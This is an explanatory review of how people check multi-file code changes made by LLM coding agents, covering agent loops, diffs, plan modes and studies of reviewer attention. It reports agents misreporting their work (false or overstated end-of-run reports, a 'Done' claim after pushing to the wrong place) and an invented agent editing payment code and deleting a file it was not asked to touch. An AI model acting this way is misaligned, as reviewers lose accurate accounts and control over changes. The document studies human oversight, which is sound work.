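# Interfaces for reviewing multi-file code changes made by LLM coding agents

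## Multi-file changes by coding agents and the points where people review them

A coding agent is software that carries out programming tasks given in words by reading a codebase, editing files and running commands. It uses a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines the agent as the LLM plus a "coding harness", the conventional software that sends requests to the model and executes the operations specified in the model's output. Examples of coding agents are Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex. Such tools entered the mainstream in 2025.

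A coding agent can change many files in one run, and a person then has to decide whether to accept the result. Ververs and colleagues found among practitioners in both 2025 and 2026 that this person remains accountable for the code. Interfaces for this decision range from plain lists of changed lines to written plans, diagrams of a codebase and zoomable canvases. How useful each is depends on how the agent arrived at the change and when the person looks at it.

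### How a coding agent works through a task

A coding agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's Codex. The harness, the software that runs the loop, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are operations it can perform, such as running a command. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, such as a note that it has added a file, though Bolin notes that the main output is often the edited code on the user's machine.

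The loop that runs a coding agent can be as short as 18 lines of Python, as in Ark, a teaching agent that Valente (2026) presents in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish by proposing a change. On six of the ten tasks in Valente's benchmark, Ark listed the files, read some of them, proposed a change, applied it and ran the tests. Commercial agents have more tools, but the model usually chooses the next step, as it does in Ark. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 agents and counts nine in which the LLM alone selects the next tool.

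The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must resend any context it needs with each request. Ark resends the last four rounds and a summary of which files the model has read and what it has searched for. The model therefore works from the part of the codebase it has opened. Ark's standing instructions require the model to read every file it edits, but do not require it to read the files that depend on them.

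In one task, Valente asked Ark to rename a product-search function in a small e-commerce program. Ark renamed the function and updated the visible test, but left one module importing the old name. The visible tests passed, but hidden tests, which Ark could not access, failed with an import error. Valente ran each task once, with one model, so the case shows how such a failure can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

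### Repositories, commits, diffs and pull requests

Developers keep a project's files in a repository, a folder that also holds the history of those files. Each entry in the history is a commit, which is a saved set of changes with a short message. Edits on disk that are not part of any commit are called uncommitted, and a developer can discard them without leaving a trace in the history.

A diff shows what was added, removed or changed between two versions of files. The example below, from a fictional online shop, shows a change to the function that places an order.

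```
--- a/orders/service.py
+++ b/orders/service.py
@@ -41,5 +41,6 @@ def place_order(cart, customer):
     order = create_order(cart, customer)
     reserve_stock(order)
+    send_confirmation(order)
     charge = payments.charge(order)
     order.mark_paid(charge)
     return order
```

The numbers between the `@@` signs show that five lines starting at line 41 in the old version correspond to six lines starting at line 41 in the new one. A plus sign marks an added line, a minus sign marks a removed one, and unmarked lines provide context. Programmers call each block of changes a hunk. A change to six files may contain dozens of hunks, which most tools list file by file.

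A pull request is a set of changes that its author submits for review before they join the shared codebase. It has a title, a description and a diff, and other people can comment on individual lines. When someone with permission accepts it, the changes merge into the codebase.

### An invented change to an online shop

The shop's developer asks a coding agent to send customers a confirmation email when they place an order. Before it edits anything, the agent writes a plan of what it intends to change and where. The plan lists five files, but the agent then deviates from it.

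| File | In the plan? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| `orders/service.py` | Yes | Edited it to send the email |
| `mail/sender.py` | Yes, as a new file | Created it |
| `mail/templates.py` | Yes, as a new file | Created it |
| `config.py` | Yes | Edited it |
| `tests/test_orders.py` | Yes | Nothing |
| `payments/client.py` | No | Edited it |
| `notify.py` | No | Deleted it |
| `returns/service.py` | No | Nothing, although it still uses `notify.py` |

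The result has four problems. First, `send_confirmation` comes before `payments.charge` in the hunk above, so a customer whose card is declined still receives a confirmation email. Second, the agent changed the rules for retrying failed payment requests in `payments/client.py`, although nobody asked it to. Third, that file is outside the task's scope, the parts of the codebase the task was meant to affect. Fourth, the test included in the plan is missing.

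The remaining problem is in a file the agent never touched. `returns/service.py` imports `notify.py`, which no longer exists. An import at the top of a Python file runs when the program loads that file, and a missing module stops the program there. This import is inside a function, so it runs only when the shop processes a return. If none of the existing tests processes a return, the tests pass, the shop starts normally, and the import fails the first time a customer sends something back. This is a silent defect, an error that passes every check the reviewer can see.

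The files in this example are fictional, but the broken import closely resembles Valente's renamed function. Valente's error at least showed up as soon as the hidden tests loaded the code.

### Four points at which a person can check the work

People can first review a change as a plan, before any code has changed. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a terminal agent with a separate planning component that has only read-only tools, so it cannot edit files. The harness displays the finished plan, and the user either sends it back with comments or approves it so the agent can start editing. A correction takes little work at this stage. The shop's developer could ask whether the email should wait for the payment, but could not object to the edit in `payments/client.py`, because the plan does not contain it.

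During the run, the harness may stop and ask for permission. Bolin explains that Codex's prompt lists the folders the agent may write to and includes instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. Ark asks once, near the end, when it shows the proposed change and the command that would apply it, then waits for approval. Permission prompts cover actions that a diff leaves out, such as installing software or contacting another system without changing a line of the project. But they arrive one at a time, so a request to delete `notify.py` looks harmless to anyone who does not remember that the returns code uses it.

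When the agent stops, its edits are usually still uncommitted, and the developer can inspect them in the editor or in the agent's own application. GitHub's beginners' guide to the Copilot app describes one such view. One panel shows added lines in green and deleted lines in red, and the user can accept the changes, comment on them or ask for more. Panels beside it run commands and display the website. The shop's developer might place a trial order there, see the email arrive and feel reassured, but only an order with a failing card would expose the mistake.

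The pull request comes last, and is normally when other people become involved. The diff may be the same one the developer has already seen, but it now comes with a description, often written by the agent. In the shop example, the diff contains six files. A reviewer who reads the relevant lines closely can see that the email call has moved and the retry rules have changed. The diff does not include `returns/service.py`, which has not changed, or show that a test is missing.

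### How reviewing an agent differs from reviewing a colleague

Code review among colleagues is light and informal: one or more developers read another's proposed change before it merges. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* that teams value it not only for finding defects but also for spreading knowledge of the code, discussing design and teaching one another. Much of reviewing is working out what the author meant. Several parts of this practice stop working when the author is an agent.

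The reviewer is often the person who wrote the prompt. Heander and colleagues see this as shortening the process, because the person who set the task already knows its purpose and often the codebase too. Acceptance also becomes provisional, since the reviewer may accept part of a change, ask for another attempt and review again. But nobody else may ever review the change. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examines, 79.0% of the merged pull requests made by a person with AI received no review or comment from anybody else. A developer who forgets to mention payment in the prompt may therefore be the only person to read the code that emails customers who haven't paid.

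Whether agents make larger changes than people is less settled. Heander and colleagues write that an agent's change is typically larger than a person's and spans more files. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, could measure size at only one company, where pull requests labelled as AI-authored had a median of 66 changed lines, against 41 for the others. The number of files per pull request, however, did not grow with AI use. Ververs and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' pull requests tended to be structurally simpler than people's. The evidence is therefore stronger that agents' changes have more lines than that they span more files.

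A reviewer can ask a colleague why a line is there, and learns over the years what mistakes that colleague tends to make. An agent can also explain its code on request, but the explanation is more generated text, and Heander and colleagues warn that it may be a confabulation, a plausible account that does not match how the code was produced. The agent also presents risky and routine lines with the same apparent confidence, which does not help the reviewer tell them apart.

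*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents wrote at the end of a run, sampled from real working sessions, with the record of what each agent had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one of those cases, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place and the relevant pull request had not changed.

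*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. The two results are compatible. Gong and colleagues used a rough automatic score, which checked, for instance, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. In a hand-checked sample, the score caught only 55% of the mismatches. A description can also name the right files but describe behaviour that the code does not deliver. Among the mismatches they sorted by hand, 45% described changes that the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes that the agent had made. An account of the shop's new email feature that omitted `payments/client.py` would fall into the second group.

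Reviewers cannot reliably judge a change by reading the model's reasoning instead of its report. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning text of four openly available models on 100 programming tasks, 400 runs in all. At least 9.6% of the checkable claims were wrong, and the models were wrong more often about how the existing code behaved (13.5%) than about what the task required (5.5%). Two thirds of the 188 incorrect changes traced back to such an error. But 97% of the successful runs also contained errors, so a reviewer who finds a mistake in the reasoning learns very little about whether the change is bad. The full reasoning text is also typically unavailable for commercial models.

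### The growth of review load

He and colleagues studied pull requests and AI-tool logs from a mid-sized business-software company. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. To estimate the effect of AI tools, they compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at first use and kept rising as use accumulated. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

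The company's total volume of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers reached only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment.

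These review figures are counts over time at one firm. Unlike the estimate for individual output, they have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. He and colleagues regard the firm as an unusually favourable site, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, and treat their results as an upper bound. They found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That counts against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss defects that nobody has yet encountered.

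In *Reviewing code in the agent era*, written for Linear, which sells a review tool, Pekala recalls being tempted to approve changes quickly just to keep the queue short. Evidence from beyond a single firm is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review throughout the period, with no decline like the one He and colleagues observed. The share was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request.

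## How people review agent-written code and what they miss

Counts of reviews and comments measure how often people look at a change, but not whether they would notice a mistake in it. To measure that, researchers need code with known mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in an agent's code and recorded who found them.

### An experiment with planted defects

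The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each worked through six short tasks. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent edited the file directly. They could then read or edit the code, run it on inputs of their choice and question the agent. The function had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

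The researchers decided in advance whether the agent's code would be correct or defective in each task. In a third of the tasks it was correct, in a third it had a silent defect that passed the checks, and in a third it had a blatant defect, such as returning nothing, that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants did two rounds of three tasks, with one of each kind per round. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

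Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. They readily noticed the blatant defects, but the study design nearly forced them to, since they couldn't submit a function that failed the checks. Some of the six silent defects were much harder to find than others.

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
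|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report the current status of each machine | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
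| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% figure depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Participants' confidence, however, hardly changed from task to task.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, measured by participants' ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the agent's work, such as rereading the requirements, running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. Many participants felt confident and actively checked the agent's work but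 still submitted broken code.

### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did some checking of the agent's code beyond the automatic checks. The researchers classified each participant's messages, test runs and edits to see how far this checking got.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone and missed the defect | 6 |
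| The participant made only generic checks and missed the defect | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| The participant produced output that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect without a targeted check | 2 |

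In the billing task, for example, the agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, a typical generic check, would not necessarily expose this bug, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible case to test. A test that charges a member and refunds the same amount would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Asking the agent to "check" the solution without naming anything to examine also counted as a generic check. One participant mostly copied the instructions into the prompt and asked the agent to handle edge cases. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues do not object to having the agent write tests in itself, but argue that it helps only if the person understands what the tests cover and leave out.

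Participants checked no more often in the second round than in the first, but they checked better. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. Only the increase in recognition was statistically significant after accounting for differences between tasks. Participants had seen their first results before the second round, and one recalled suspecting that "there might be a trap in the questions". The second-round success rate of 51% therefore describes people who had just learned that their checking may have missed something, and few reviewers at work get such prompt feedback.

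### Confidence, time and the effect of a visible failure

Participants missed the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves on average 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who gave high ratings throughout did not check more than people who gave low ones. A single answer to "how carefully did you check this?" would therefore be of little use in a review tool.

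Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of this difference must be time spent repairing the code after finding the defect. Participants who fixed it also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking but does not prove it. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably separate success from failure, so they offer little basis for software that detects inattentive reviewers.

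Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect on the share fixed. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, so they were no more likely than the others to suspect that they needed help.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came right after a blatant one, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. One person interviewed before the experiment described how such care fades: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

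The size of this effect is doubtful. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants who had not yet encountered a blatant defect in that round fixed 39% of the silent ones. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, so the 9.1% rate is probably due in part to chance or to those six people. Across both orders, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a blatant defect (40%) as before one (39%).

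The experiment also provides little direct evidence about multi-file changes. Each task involved a single function, and participants had all the requirements in front of them. They did not have to work out which other file might depend on the code, as a reviewer of the online shop would to find the broken import in `returns/service.py`. The stakes were low, as one participant pointed out, and the researchers did not compare interfaces. The experiment does show that people can miss a defect in a short function even when they have been told that passing the checks guarantees little.

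### Attention during and after a run

Reviewers also have to stay attentive during longer runs. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Their experience ranged from under a year to more than ten years. Cline first proposed a plan, and three of the four engineers read it and the surrounding conversation carefully. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two of them looked around the room. Another saw the results and said they weren't reading all of that, which gave the paper its title.

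At the end, the engineers mostly judged the work by whether it produced the right Excel file. When they were then questioned without access to the code, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could reliably summarise what the first function did. The function count is a poor measure of understanding, since a competent reviewer may not count them, but failing to explain the first function is more worrying. The study had only four participants and one small task, so it is only suggestive evidence that attention falls after planning.

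In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) measured something similar with 11 students. Each student spent 20 minutes with a chat assistant, which proposed code for them to apply, and 20 minutes with an agent, which edited the files itself. They worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar codebase in the other. The researchers split each session into cycles, from one prompt to the next, and noted what the student looked at in each cycle.

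Students read code in 62% of cycles on the unfamiliar codebase and 73% on their own project when using the chat assistant, compared with 34% and 29% when using the agent. They looked at the running application more often with the agent (83% of cycles) than with the chat assistant (47%). Their most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the application, without looking at the code or the agent's account of its work.

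Checking the visible result is often sensible. When one student asked the agent to make a shadow bigger, the quickest way to check the change was to look at the shadow. In the shop, the same check would miss the changed retry rules in `payments/client.py`, which have no visible effect until a payment request fails.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who read less code also use less mental effort. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 students read short pieces of Java code, with and without a chat assistant to explain them. As they read, the students pressed a button each time a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated, which it did every few seconds. Slower responses indicate that reading the code is taking up more of a student's mental capacity.

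Students with the assistant responded 11.2% more slowly but did not rate the work as significantly harder. They were still 6.9% slower during a quiz on the code, after the assistant was taken away. Quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 when students had read the code with the assistant and 3.23 when they had read it without. White and colleagues attribute the added load to reading the code and managing the assistant at the same time. About a quarter of the students described reading the explanations instead of the code, including one who "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead".

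The students had a chat assistant in a separate window and no agent, and the longest piece of code was about 70 lines. Quiz scores were close to the maximum, so the study could not have detected much benefit from the explanations. A heavier load can also indicate useful engagement. Still, the result is a warning for designers of review interfaces, because an explanation beside the code is one more thing to read and compare.

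Studies that recorded brain activity differ on the direction of the effect. Schutz and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain with a headset and found signs of a higher load with the agent than with the chat assistant. They did not test these results statistically, because their data for one combination of tool and project came from only three students. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared programming with and without AI and found signs of lower engagement with AI, in brain activity during the first task and in blinking during the second.

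Both results could be right because the studies make different comparisons. A person who no longer has to write code may do less mental work overall yet find supervising an agent harder than talking to a chat assistant. None of these studies supports judging a review's quality by how much effort the reviewer felt it took.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so to do less checking of one's own. It can lead a person to accept something wrong that the system proposed (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not raise or deal with it (an error of omission). In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) gives approving a duplicated routine as an example of an error of commission in code review, and overlooking a missing test as an example of an error of omission.

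The shop's developer could make an error of commission by approving the new retry rules or the hunk that sends the confirmation email before taking payment. They could make an error of omission by not noticing that a test is missing or that `returns/service.py` imports a deleted file.

A diff helps reviewers find mistakes in the changes an agent made much more than it helps them notice changes the agent should have made but didn't, because reviewers have to think of those without anything on the screen to prompt them.

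Spinellis, a software engineering expert writing on his own site, adds two reasons why agent-written code is hard to judge. First, programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it, or the change will probably not work, but reviewers can approve an agent's change that passes the automatic tests while wrongly believing they understand the code. Second, language models produce likely-looking text, so even their faulty code tends to look right. He cites psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines, and suggests that the same may be true of algorithms and software designs.

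Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit this account but do not confirm it, because all the code in their experiment came from an agent and participants might have missed the same defects in a colleague's work. Burelli and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which developers accepted suggestions from an AI with less scrutiny than suggestions from a human partner. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers who knew that code came from an LLM performed better but had a higher mental workload. Automation bias is thus a plausible reason for some of the missed defects, and the difficulty of finding them is probably another.

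### Four shortcuts for reviewing finished work

Experienced developers know that agents make mistakes, and they have habits for dealing with them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

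The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before a task, for instance by listing things that the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent. They also watched it run, though most did so rarely, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about the fourth kind, reviewing the result. They found this hard because code they had not written felt unfamiliar, and because every correction could change something else, which made them feel they had to review everything again.

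Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope with this. Their interviews show why developers use them but not how often the shortcuts fail, so whether a shortcut is sound has to be judged case by case.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. This is sound for decisions that are in the plan, provided that the agent followed it. Reviewers can check that fairly easily by comparing the plan with the list of changed files. For the shop, this reveals the edit to `payments/client.py`, the deletion of `notify.py` and the missing test. The comparison is less useful when the plan lacks detail. Another developer said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." If the shop's plan says only that `orders/service.py` will send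 an email, the comparison does not reveal that the email call is misplaced.

Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if the tests fully captured what the product needed, nobody would have to look at the code. That is true, but the condition is very hard to meet, because a passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it exercises. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the automatic checks, and in all six cases where a participant relied on those checks alone, the defect remained. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, and testing mixed-case input separately. The shop's tests have a similar gap, because none of them processes a return.

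Tests are also weaker evidence when the agent wrote them. If it misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. To avoid this, a person needs to decide what the tests should check, but does not need to write them.

Another shortcut was to skim. One developer looked over the names and inputs of all the functions in a change and asked whether each was needed. Another spot-checked for important files that the agent might have missed, and had the agent diagram how data moved through the code in large pull requests. Skimming works for problems visible at that level of detail, such as the presence of `payments/client.py` in the shop's file list when that file has nothing to do with email. But the defect in the class-times task was a `<=` that should have been `<`, and only one of 12 participants fixed it.

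Developers also skimmed the agent's summaries and stated reasons. This matters because more than a third of the end-of-run reports that Yang and colleagues examined contained a false or unsupported claim. A diagram drawn by the agent can be wrong in the same way unless software derives it directly from the code.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking the code "looked legit". This shortcut is the hardest to defend because people rely on it most when they are least able to spot an error. In the planted-defect experiment, the least skilled programmers fixed the fewest defects.

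Schutz and colleagues similarly found that students who used the agent on unfamiliar code reported more trust in AI than those who used it on their own projects, although the quality of the two groups' work did not measurably differ. This evidence is weak because the groups had only six and five students and also differed in where they used the chat assistant.

Trusting code without understanding it is reasonable for a prototype that its author will throw away, or when somebody who knows the subject will check the work. One developer instead gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If the prompt for the shop's email feature doesn't mention declined cards, both agents may write code that sends the email too early.

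### Choosing where to look

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that agents produce more than anyone can fully follow, so developers take these shortcuts because they have to settle for good-enough review, not because they are lazy. Participants in both parts of *Looks Fine to Me* took a similar view, checking more when a task was important and less when they were short of time. Dissanayake and colleagues agree that reviewing everything in full would defeat the purpose of delegating work.

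One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line in serious projects, because coworkers make decisions that rely on the developer knowing how the code works. That is a strong reason to read everything even when the code has no defects, but doing so takes more time as agents get better.

In the planted-defect experiment, participants took five minutes longer on tasks where they found the silent defect than on tasks where they missed it. One task in three contained such a defect. If five more minutes always exposed the defect, reviewing every task for that much longer would add roughly 15 minutes of review per defect found. If only one change in a hundred had a defect, it would add roughly 500 minutes, or more than eight hours.

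Eight hours may still be worth spending if the defect would charge thousands of customers twice. In general, a check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *c* > *t*

where *p* is the probability that this part of the change is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check would expose the error, *c* is the cost of missing it and *t* is the cost of the time the check takes. Trust calibration means matching the care spent on each part of a change to the risk that the part is wrong. In these terms, a long run of good work by an agent is a fair reason to lower *p* on average, but it says little about an unusual edit to the payment code.

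The inequality also explains why generic checks help so little. Rerunning a supplied example takes a few seconds, but if the example doesn't exercise the risky behaviour, *d* is close to zero. Most participants who missed a defect had spent time on checks that could not have found it. A better idea of what might be wrong would have helped them more than extra time.

An interface could supply some of those ideas. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what the passing checks establish and pointing out requirements that no test covers. Catalan and colleagues propose replacing long text with diagrams and using "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think for themselves before continuing. Neither team tested its proposals. In the blog post *AI Coding Agents Need Smaller Review Surfaces*, the developer Crosley (2026) suggests reserving such obstacles for changes that put users, security,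 data, money or the software's architecture at risk.

In the shop, a developer with ten minutes could spend almost no time on `mail/templates.py`, where a mistake would mean an oddly worded email. The edit to `payments/client.py` deserves a line-by-line reading, because it affects money and nobody asked for it. Any trial order should use a card that the bank will decline. The developer also needs to check what else used the deleted `notify.py`. Searching the codebase for its name takes a few seconds and turns up the broken import in `returns/service.py`.

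## Showing the plan before code is changed, and checking edits against it

Users can correct a plan before the agent changes any code, and later compare it with the files that changed. Several coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent can't edit files until the user approves a plan.

### What happens in a plan mode

OpenDev, the terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, starts planning when the user types `/plan` or a request contains wording such as "design" or "architect". The main agent passes the job to its read-only planner, which reads files, searches the code and looks up where functions are defined. The planner then works out the order of the changes and writes a plan file with seven sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks.

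The main agent displays this file for the user to approve or send back. Once the user approves it, the agent tracks its progress through the steps as it edits. If something unexpected turns up, such as a failing test that points to a deeper problem, the agent can ask the planner to revise the plan. An earlier version of OpenDev had no separate planner and instead switched the main agent in and out of a restricted state. The agent sometimes failed to leave that state, and the user had to switch it back manually.

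According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code plans a change, it reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but cannot edit the source until the user approves. The exception is a terminal session in which the user has enabled the option to bypass permission checks. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work mostly without prompts, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

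Approving a plan in Claude Code therefore also sets how much the agent may do without asking, and this permission extends beyond the files in the plan. The first option normally starts "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request. Where auto mode is unavailable, the agent may, without asking, edit anything in the working folder and run common file commands there, including `rm`, which deletes files. In the online shop, it could then delete `notify.py` without asking, even though that file wasn't in the plan.

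The code editor Cursor places more emphasis on asking the user questions. According to its *Plan Mode* page, the agent asks the user to clarify the requirements, researches the codebase and writes a plan, which the user can edit before clicking a button to build it. In Cursor's launch announcement, the plan is a file in Markdown, a plain-text format, with file paths and code references. The user can add or remove to-do items. For the shop's email feature, a question about declined cards during planning could prevent the misplaced email call.

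A plan mode does not always stop the agent from changing files. xAI's *Plan Mode* page warns that the mode in xAI's coding agent blocks the editing tools but not shell commands, which can also write to files. The block also does not apply to subagents that the main agent starts. To be sure that nothing changed during planning, a user should check the uncommitted changes before approving the plan.

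### Commenting on a plan

The simplest way to object to a plan is to reply in the chat, but some interfaces let users comment on particular lines. xAI's agent opens the finished plan in a preview, where the user can comment on a line or range of lines, then either ask for changes or approve the plan with the comments attached. This preview appears even if the user has told the agent to approve its other actions automatically. Mux, an agent application from Coder, displays the plan as formatted text in the chat, with a button that opens it in the user's editor.

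Plannotator is a separate, open-source tool for reviewing plans and diffs. *Local Diff Review for Coding Agents*, by backnotprop, describes its diff view, which opens in a browser. The user selects lines and writes comments or replacement code, and Plannotator sends these to the agent grouped by file and sorted by line number.

A line comment shows which step the user objects to. If the shop's plan includes the step "call `send_confirmation` when an order is placed", the developer could write "only after the charge succeeds" beside it. If the developer wrote this in chat instead, the agent might apply it to the wrong step of a long plan. This advantage of line comments is plausible, but none of these makers reports testing it.

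In all these products, users review the plan as text. None of the product descriptions mentions drawing the planned edits on a structure map, a diagram of a codebase's parts and the dependencies between them. Unlike a list of paths, such a drawing could show which other parts use the files the agent intends to change. For the shop, it might show everything that places orders through `orders/service.py`. It would not lead the developer to `returns/service.py`, because the returns code depends on a file whose deletion isn't in the plan.

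### What plans contain

Most plans stay on the developer's machine, but some end up in public repositories. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026. It looked only in the folders where Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini are expected to keep plans, and found 85 plan files in ten repositories. The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had more than 5,000.

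Two researchers independently sorted the plans' main sections by content, then settled their disagreements. The three most common kinds of content were:

| Content | Plans that had it (of 85) | What it tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 | What to do, such as updating files or removing old code |
| Files and locations | 46 | Which files, modules or tests to inspect or change |
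| Testing and validation | 40 | How to check that the work is complete |

Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan without all three is probably too vague to guide an agent. Many of these plans don't meet that standard, since 39 had no section on files and 45 had none on testing, though some may have covered those topics under another heading. Either way, software that checks edits against a plan cannot assume that the plan contains a clear list of files.

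The sample is a poor guide to plans in general because one repository supplied 66 of the 85 files, and one developer wrote 64 of those. In the other nine repositories, implementation steps were still the most common content, but sections on architecture and on build tools appeared about as often as sections on files or testing. Only seven of the plans changed after their first commit, so most were records of a single task rather than maintained documents. The study did not test whether having a plan led to better code.

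### How developers build plans and set limits

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise the work. The researchers then analysed 102 Reddit discussions about coding agents from May to August 2026. Both the developers and the Reddit users treated planning as a cycle of drafting, criticism and revision that ends when the developer is satisfied.

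Some developers drafted a plan themselves and asked the agent to look for gaps. Others had the agent interview them until it had no more questions. One had Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it repeatedly until the two agreed. This can expose a missing detail, unless both models overlook it.

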